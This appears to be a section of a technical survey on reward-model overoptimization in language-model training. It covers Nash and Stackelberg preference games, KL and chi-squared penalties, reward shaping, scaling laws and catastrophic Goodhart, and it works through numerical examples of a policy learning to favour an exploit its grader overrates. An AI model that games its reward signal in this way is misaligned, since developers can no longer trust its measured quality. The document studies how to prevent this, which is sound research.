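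Experiments by Hosseini and colleagues show that the approach can still work at modest scale. With 64 samples per prompt, Best-of-Nash raised one model's win rate over reference answers from 62.9% to 73.5% on summaries and from 23.9% to 48.8% on UltraFeedback, a set of general instructions. On summaries, the win rate kept rising up to 64 samples. A separate language model judged the results on 100 prompts per dataset, so the gains don't come only from satisfying the preference model used for selection. But an exploit as rare as X would appear among 64 samples less than 1% of the time, so this test provides little evidence about rare exploits. Hosseini and colleagues also warn that their methods may inherit the preference model's biases on unfamiliar prompts.

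### Errors of pairwise judges

These examples assume that a preference model consistently favors some bad responses. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that models can win pairwise comparisons with worse responses by appealing to features a judge wrongly favors, and that scoring responses separately is more robust. This counts against the idea that comparisons are inherently safer than scores. It doesn't show that a reward model's scores are safer, though, because developers usually fit reward models to pairwise comparisons, which may contain the same errors.

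Pairwise verdicts can also be unstable. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini score each response in a pair separately on a 10-point scale. The average gaps between the two responses were only 0.19 and 0.36 points, and neither was statistically significant. When the same judges had to choose between the responses, they picked winners but often changed their choices when asked again. Random changes are less dangerous than consistent errors, because a policy can exploit a judge only if the judge's errors lean in the same direction on average. If a judge picks each of two equally good responses half the time, its average verdict is correct, and training only needs more samples to average out the noise.

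Cycles were common in Pásztor and colleagues' smaller experiments, and they cite earlier reports of cycles in human feedback and in language models' judgments. A cycle isn't by itself evidence of an error, but a Nash policy gives some probability to every response in the cycle, including any that exploits the preference model.

Preference for length is a consistent error that can change which policy appears better. On AlpacaEval 2.0, Pásztor and colleagues' follower had a win rate of 34.5% before correction for length, compared with 40.2% for the model trained with direct preference optimization. After correction, the follower was well ahead. This is evidence that the judge used for testing was biased, but it doesn't show that self-play learned to exploit the bias, because the correction raised the follower's score, which suggests that its answers were relatively short. The long-winded critics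 in Kenton and colleagues' debate experiments are clearer evidence of exploitation.

### Risk-sensitive preference games

*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* addresses a different weakness of Nash learning, that an average win rate can hide serious failures. Suppose one response wins 60% of the time against every response an opponent might give, while another wins 80% of the time against three-quarters of the opponent's responses and never against the rest. Both average 60%. In a *risk-sensitive preference game*, a measure that gives more weight to bad outcomes replaces the average. One such measure, conditional value at risk, averages only the worst fraction of outcomes. Over the worst quarter, the first response scores 60% and the second scores zero.

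The policy can apply this caution to opponents' responses, groups of annotators, prompts or its own sampled responses. For a given prompt, only the first two change the equilibrium, while the other two affect how training proceeds.

In the first example, giving more weight to a policy's worst opponent doesn't remove X and even makes it look safer. According to the preference model, X's lowest win rate is 50%, against itself, while A's is 40%, against X.

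Scoring responses by the least favorable group of annotators could help if the exploit fools only some annotators. Suppose the model has learned that X beats A 85% of the time with each of two groups but only 10% of the time with a third, and all three are the same size. X still beats A 60% of the time on average, but under this scoring a policy that always gives A would not gain by switching to X. This protection requires the data to identify the groups and the model to learn that one of them dislikes X.

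The paper tested its methods on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. A response won only if a language-model judge preferred it and a separate model rated it safer. On the hardest eighth of randomly chosen prompts, the best risk-sensitive policy won 37.1% of the time, compared with 27.1% for the corresponding policy trained on averages. The test had only 100 prompts, so the hardest eighth is about a dozen, and the two results have margins of 9.5 and 12.3 points. Across four kinds of prompt, the average gain on the hardest quarter ranged from 0.2 to 5.0 points, depending on the risk measure and training method.

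The researchers also evaluated their policies with other preference models, reasoning that a sharp drop in performance would suggest reward hacking. But they trained those models on the same data, so all of them could overrate the same exploit. The separate safety rating is a better check, at least for exploits that make a response less safe.

The paper also includes a Stackelberg game. The policy leads, and the follower, instead of a grader, is a running estimate of the bias that comes from measuring risk with few samples. In a small simulation with 15 samples per step, correcting for this bias reduced the remaining squared error about fiftyfold. The correction does not fix errors in the preference model.

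One of the paper's theorems limits how much such errors can change the equilibrium policy. When the policy optimizes averages, the KL divergence between the equilibrium policies of two preference models is at most the square of (largest difference in preferences)/τ. In the first example, the largest error is 0.55, so at τ = 0.05 the bound is 121, which is too weak to rule out a policy that mostly gives X. The theorem protects the policy only when the penalty τ is large compared with the preference model's largest error.

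### Doubting the preference model itself

A policy can also be trained to withstand errors in the preference model. In Ahmed and colleagues' robust game, an adversary can change the preference model within a fixed distance. Whether this removes an exploit depends on how much the adversary can change each comparison. Suppose, in a simplified version of the first example, the adversary can shift every comparison between different responses by up to 10 percentage points. A policy that always gives X is still guaranteed to win 50% of the time, while one that always gives A might win only 30%, so the robust policy still always gives X.

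Uncertainty about preferences has to be greater where data are scarce. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* describes earlier work that builds a set of preference models consistent with the data and optimizes against the worst of them, but notes that this is computationally inefficient. If the data contain few comparisons involving a particular response, some models in the set will predict that it loses badly. This protects against errors caused by missing data, but not against errors that annotators make consistently, because more data would only increase the model's confidence in those errors.

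New comparisons can correct the preference model directly, but how well they do so depends on which responses are compared. Once a policy always gives X, pairing its responses with each other only compares X with X, which provides no information about A or B. Pairing them with the reference policy's responses would quickly expose the error, because people would reject X more than nine times in ten.

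New comparisons can't help when people prefer the bad response. In the earlier example, even a perfect preference model would favor the fluent wrong answer, and the unpenalized Nash policy would always give it.

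## Policies held close to their starting point, 2022 to 2026

In several of the games so far, a KL penalty limited how fully a policy responded to its grader. The penalty also determines the policy's exact best response, so a grader that leads can calculate how the policy will respond to any reward.

### The penalized response

The policy's objective for a single prompt is again

J(π) = E_π[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

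Define a policy that multiplies each reference probability by exp(reward/β):

π\*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log(π\*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. When we substitute this into J, the terms in π₀ cancel:

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*)

Z doesn't depend on π, so J is highest when the KL term is zero. This makes π\* the only best response.

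Game theorists use almost the same formula for players who make mistakes. In a *quantal response equilibrium*, each player chooses better options more often than worse ones and responds to the equally imperfect choices of the others. In the most common version, the probabilities are proportional to exp(payoff/β). A KL-penalized policy behaves this way if its reference policy gives all responses equal probability. Otherwise, it also favors responses that are more likely under the reference policy.

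*Privacy Without Regret* (Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury, 2026) uses the following result. Suppose we draw n responses from the reference policy, add Gumbel noise with scale β to each score, and keep the response with the highest total. As n grows, the distribution of the chosen response approaches π\*. A penalized policy therefore acts like one that perfectly maximizes rewards with random noise added.

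The inspection game shows how this affects a leader. Suppose the policy has β = 0.25 and a reference policy that exploits half the time. If the grader responds in the same imperfect way and neither side leads, the grader checks strictly 36% of the time and the policy exploits 43% of the time, which is near the Nash equilibrium. A grader that leads and optimizes fully does best by checking strictly about 62% of the time. The policy then exploits 3% of the time, and the grader earns 3.29. This is less than the 3.67 the grader could earn against a perfect optimizer that breaks ties in the grader's favor, but the payoff no longer depends on how the policy breaks ties.

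### How far a reward can move the policy

A leader that can choose any reward can produce any policy that gives every response a positive probability. To produce a target policy π₁, it sets

r(y) = β log(π₁(y)/π₀(y))

and the exponential turns π₀ into π₁. The penalty doesn't limit such a leader, which can offset a larger β with larger rewards. It has no best commitment either, because it can always raise the reward of its favorite response a little further.

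If rewards are limited to the range from 0 to B, they can change the ratio between two responses' probabilities by at most a factor of exp(B/β). Since r is at most B and Z is at least 1, log(π\*/π₀) is at most B/β for every response, so the KL divergence is also at most B/β. With β = 1, a response that the reference policy gives 1% of the time can reach at most 17% if B = 3 and 99.6% if B = 10.

### The reward-shaping game

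*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, builds a Stackelberg game on this response. The leader has an estimate U of the user's utility and gives the policy a reward r between 0 and B. The policy responds with π\*, and the leader's objective is the average of U over the policy's outputs. As in PARL, the grader leads, but the closed form for π\* makes PARL's second derivatives unnecessary.

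If the leader raises the reward of response y slightly, its payoff changes at the rate

π\*(y) · [U(y) − average U] / β

So it gains by raising the reward of every response better than the current average and lowering the reward of every worse one, until each reward reaches a limit. The best reward is therefore B for responses above a threshold and 0 for those below it, where the threshold equals the average utility of the resulting policy.

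The paper's example is a political question with two possible answers. The reference policy gives a left-leaning answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the left-leaning answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2, and β is 1. If the leader uses these values as rewards, the policy gives the neutral answer 23% of the time and average utility is 1.23. If the leader instead sets the rewards to 0 and 3, the policy gives the neutral answer 69% of the time and average utility is 1.69. This average lies between the user's values for the two answers, so the threshold is consistent.

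Leading matters a great deal in this game because the leader has a reason to prefer one reward to another only when it anticipates the policy's response. Once the policy is fixed, the reward has no further effect on the leader's payoff, so the leader's gain from deviating is always zero. Every reward, including the unshaped reward and one that favors the worse answer, therefore forms a Nash equilibrium with the policy's response to it.

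However, the gain in the example comes from weakening the penalty. A reward gap of 3 with β = 1 produces the same policy as a gap of 1 with β = 1/3. For any limit on KL divergence from the reference policy, using U itself as the reward, with the right β, gives the highest average U. Shaping helps when the leader cannot change β, or when the goal is to limit how far the odds between any two responses can move.

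The experiments tested shaping on models with fixed weights, using the reward to steer the choice of each next token. The threshold was estimated from ten candidates, and a smooth curve replaced the sharp step. In all six comparisons, using Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on two datasets, shaping produced a higher average reward than the unshaped method and two simpler ways of rescaling rewards. The gains were modest. On one dataset, Qwen's average rose from 3.23 to 3.33, compared with 2.76 without any steering.

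GPT-4 also compared 300 pairs of responses in each setting. It rated the shaped method's response as better or equal 66.8% of the time against the unshaped method, and 69.6% and 66.7% against the two rescaling methods. In individual settings, the figures ranged from 59.3% to 76%. Ties count in the shaped method's favor, so if a fifth of the comparisons were ties, it would score 60%, not 50%, against an equally good method.

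### An error in the leader's own utility

The leader's estimate U comes from a reward model, and reward models differ in how they rank responses. When the researchers used pairs of public reward models to rank ten responses to each prompt, both models ranked the same response first for only 20% of prompts in one pair and 36% in another.

Suppose a prompt has three responses. The reference policy gives them 90%, 9% and 1% of the time, and the leader believes they are worth 1, 2 and 5. The first two values are right, but the third response is an exploit with a true utility of 0. The table shows the results of several rewards.

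| Rewards for the three responses | β | Exploit's share | Believed utility | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | – | 1% | 1.13 | 1.08 |
| 1, 2, 5 (unshaped) | 1 | 32% | 2.44 | 0.82 |
| 0, 3, 3 (best for B = 3) | 1 | 7% | 1.90 | 1.55 |
| 0, 0, 4 (best for B = 4) | 1 | 36% | 2.48 | 0.70 |
| 0, 0, 10 (best for B = 10) | 1 | 99.6% | 4.98 | 0.005 |

Shaping with B = 3 nearly doubles true utility compared with the unshaped reward, but the gain comes from the bound. The unshaped rewards span a range of 4, which B = 3 doesn't allow, so the leader gets less believed utility than it did without shaping. With B = 4, the shaped and unshaped rewards have the same range, and shaping raises believed utility slightly, as expected from the theory. True utility falls because the policy exploits more.

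The switch happens at B = ln 30, or about 3.4. Below that, the policy's average believed utility is less than 2, so the second response is above the threshold and gets the full reward. Above it, the average is more than 2, and the leader stops rewarding the second response, even though it is actually the best of the three.

If the rewards stay at 0, 3, 3 but the policy optimizes harder, with β = 0.3, the probability of the first response falls almost to zero. The other two have equal rewards and keep their original odds of nine to one, so true utility rises to 1.80. A leader that correctly anticipates the stronger optimization would change the rewards to 0, 0, 3. Its believed utility would rise from 2.30 to 4.98, but true utility would fall almost to zero.

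The leader predicts the policy perfectly in both cases. Better anticipation helps it optimize its estimated utility, including the error in that estimate. The less accurate leader does better because its reward is too coarse to encode its mistaken ranking of the third response above the second.

The researchers added independent random noise to the rewards that steered Qwen, and the shaped method's average reward hardly changed, falling from 3.33 to 3.31 in one setting. Independent noise averages out over many choices, but the error in the example favors the same response every time, so this test doesn't cover it. In a harder test, the researchers steered with one reward model and scored the results with another. The shaped method still scored highest in all three settings, though in one its lead was only 0.06 points.

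In a separate test of bounds, steering Qwen more strongly with the unshaped reward raised its average reward, but GPT-4 rated its responses at least as good as the unsteered model's less than 40% of the time. A tight cap on the reward for each token prevented this decline in ratings.

### Overoptimization curves

The rise and fall of true utility under growing pressure appears even in *best-of-n* sampling, which draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score. With the three responses above, the unshaped reward gives these results:

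| n | Exploit's share | Believed utility | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.13 | 1.08 |
| 4 | 4% | 1.46 | 1.27 |
| 16 | 15% | 2.26 | 1.52 |
| 64 | 47% | 3.42 | 1.05 |
| 256 | 92% | 4.77 | 0.15 |

Small samples usually contain the second response but not the exploit, so selection helps at first.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured such curves in language models. To avoid the cost of human labels, they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for true utility. This "gold" model labeled comparisons, and they trained smaller reward models on its labels and optimized policies against those. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

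- best-of-n: d · (a − b · d)
- reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · log d)

where a and b depend on the reward model. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues fitted this curve to samples of up to 1,000 responses and correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger reward models and more data raised the peak. A policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion, so a larger policy did not overoptimize sooner. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits direct preference optimization and similar methods.

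Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If developers have M comparisons and allow a KL divergence of K, the achievable gain in true utility grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

The argument treats training as picking the best of many responses whose true utilities are independent draws from a normal distribution. The largest of m such draws exceeds the average by about √(2 log m) standard deviations. M comparisons can involve at most 2M responses, and the data contain no information for choosing among the rest. A second argument limits the gain to √(2K) standard deviations, regardless of the data.

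Developers should therefore let the KL divergence K grow in proportion to log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Doubling the useful KL divergence requires squaring the number of comparisons, for example from 1,000 to a million.

In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter gold model supplied 600 to 300,000 comparisons for reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. A straight line in √log M explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the peak gold score. A line in log M fitted almost as well, and slightly better for the smallest model with noisy labels, so the evidence is stronger for slow growth than for the square root. Aouad and colleagues used the gold model to find each peak, which developers can't do without the true utility. They have not yet tested the rule with human preferences or with trained policies.

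### When a KL penalty fails altogether

The closed form requires Z to be finite. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study rewards for which Z is infinite. They write the reward as true utility plus an error, and ask how often the reference policy's responses have extreme errors. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. If the reward is heavy-tailed, Z is infinite for every β, and the penalized objective has no maximum.

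If rewards under the starting policy have a heavy tail, another policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward while its KL divergence from the starting policy is arbitrarily close to zero. The proof moves a small probability, c/t, onto responses with rewards above t. This adds at least about c to the average reward, however large t is. The KL divergence is about c/t times the logarithm of the factor by which those responses become more common. With a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence approaches zero as t increases.

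In the table below, the policy has probability 10/t of giving a response with reward above t, which raises its average reward by at least 10 in every row. The reference policy gives such a response with probability 1/t³ in the heavy-tailed case and exp(−t) in the light-tailed case.

| t | New share of responses above t | KL, light tail | KL, heavy tail | Chi-squared, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
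| 100 | 10% | 9.7 | 1.06 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 9.9 | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 10.0 | 0.002 | 10,000,000 |

If the high rewards come from errors, true utility does not improve. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome *catastrophic Goodhart*, after the saying that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Training won't necessarily find such a policy. They think reward and KL divergence are more likely to both keep growing, in which case true utility might rise too.

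If the reward's errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility, and true utility has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises true utility without limit. This can fail when the errors depend on true utility. In one of the paper's examples, true utility has a standard normal distribution, and the reward equals true utility except for responses with utilities between −1 and 1, where it has a normally distributed error with a mean of zero. The highest rewards then go almost entirely to responses in that range, so strong optimization never raises average utility above 1.

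Kwa and colleagues tested reward models that seemed to have light tails. They used the reward model Starling 7B-alpha to score 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model, and the scores looked roughly normal. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best one 1% of the time would add 13.35 units of KL divergence but raise the average reward by only about 0.02. A wider search might still find worse cases. Because Gao and colleagues saw overoptimization anyway, Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors in practice depend on true utility.

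Bounded rewards rule out the catastrophic case, but a bound can introduce its own error. Financial returns, for example, are heavy-tailed, and a trading agent with bounded rewards would have no reason to avoid a ruinous loss once its reward reached the bound. Bounded rewards can also be inaccurate, as the example with B = 10 shows.

### The case for chi-squared penalties

The last column of the table suggests another remedy. As the policy concentrates on ever rarer responses, its KL divergence falls, but its chi-squared divergence rises. If s is the standard deviation of the reward's error under the reference policy, then

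average error under π − average error under π₀ ≤ s · √χ²(π ‖ π₀)

This is the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. It requires only that s is finite, with no assumption about independence or the shape of the tail. A limit on chi-squared divergence therefore limits how much the policy can gain from errors.

If the penalty is β/2 times the chi-squared divergence, the best response becomes

π(y) = π₀(y) · max(0, r(y) − λ) / β

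with λ chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Probability now grows in proportion to reward instead of exponentially. In the example with three responses and the unshaped reward, the two penalties give:

| β | Exploit's share, KL | True utility, KL | Exploit's share, chi-squared | True utility, chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 0.82 | 5% | 1.12 |
| 0.3 | 99.9% | 0.001 | 14% | 1.21 |
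| 0.1 | 100% | 0 | 37% | 1.26 |
| 0.03 | 100% | 0 | 100% | 0 |

The same β is not equally strict under both penalties, but the change is much more gradual under chi-squared. The exploit still dominates the policy in the end, because it has the highest reward.

Jain and colleagues compared versions of best-of-n that correspond to the two penalties. They added Gumbel noise to the scores to protect the privacy of the people whose preferences trained the reward model, but the noise also softens the selection as described earlier. If the reward model's errors are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the average error of the response that plain best-of-n selects grows without bound as n increases. With noise of scale σ, it levels off at s²/σ.

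They tested selection among 4,096 responses from the small model Phi-3-Mini, using four reward models on three sets of problems. These are three of the twelve combinations, with the percentage change in accuracy compared with a single response:

| Problems and reward model | Plain best-of-n | With Gumbel noise | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics, Oasst | −5.2% | +0.3% | +0.9% |
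| Mathematics and chemistry exams, Llama | −12.7% | +1.9% | +4.7% |
| Competition mathematics, Llama | +10.8% | +9.1% | +10.7% |

Huang and colleagues introduced the chi-squared method in 2025. Plain selection did about as well as this method when the reward model was reliable, but far worse when it was unreliable. The chi-squared method also had a higher average than the noisy version in all twelve comparisons, though many of the gaps were within the margin of error. The noise level was chosen partly for privacy, so these results don't compare the two penalties at their best settings.

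### Restrained or merely undertrained

A policy can stay near its starting point because a penalty holds it there or because training stopped early. The two can look identical. Take an update that multiplies each response's probability by exp(η · r) and rescales, with no penalty. After N steps, the policy is proportional to

π₀(y) · exp(N · η · r(y))

which is exactly the penalized response with β = 1/(Nη). Ten steps with η = 0.1 give the same policy as a penalty of β = 1, and in the example both give the exploit 32% of the time.

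Gradient training of a neural network follows this rule only approximately, but Gao and colleagues saw the same pattern. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved in KL divergence, whatever the penalty. They likened the penalty's effect to early stopping and warned that the result might depend on their training settings.

After ten more training steps without a penalty, the undertrained policy gives the exploit 95% of the time, and true utility drops from 0.82 to 0.07. A policy trained with a penalty of β = 1 keeps giving it 32% of the time however long it trains. The penalized policy has reached its best response in the game, so its deviation gain is zero. Before the extra steps, the undertrained policy could still gain 2.56 in average reward by always giving the exploit.

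A better optimizer has the same effect as more steps. If only a lack of training keeps a policy from exploiting its grader, good results today may not hold with a better optimizer or a larger computing budget. Best-of-n sampling has the same problem, since cheaper computation allows a larger n. With a penalty, a better optimizer brings the policy closer to a response that developers can calculate in advance. They still need to keep rewards on the same scale, because the response depends only on r/β. If a retrained reward model doubles the gaps between scores, the same β gives a penalty half as strong relative to the reward.

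Many runs combine the two cases. Suppose developers set β = 0.3 with the unshaped reward and stop training when the policy gives the exploit 10% of the time. The penalty seems to work, but the best response at that setting gives the exploit 99.9% of the time, and a better optimizer would reach it. If the KL divergence keeps rising with more training at the same β, the penalty was not what kept the policy close to its starting point.

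When the reward model leads, its design must account for the kind of policy that will be trained against it. If the reward is designed for a policy that stops training early, the forecast of that policy's behavior is valid only for that amount of training. Measuring KL divergence alone isn't enough, because optimization methods differ in how much reward they gain for the same divergence. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moved much further from the initial policy than best-of-n for the same increase in reward, so a KL limit that was safe with one method may allow more exploitation with a more efficient one.
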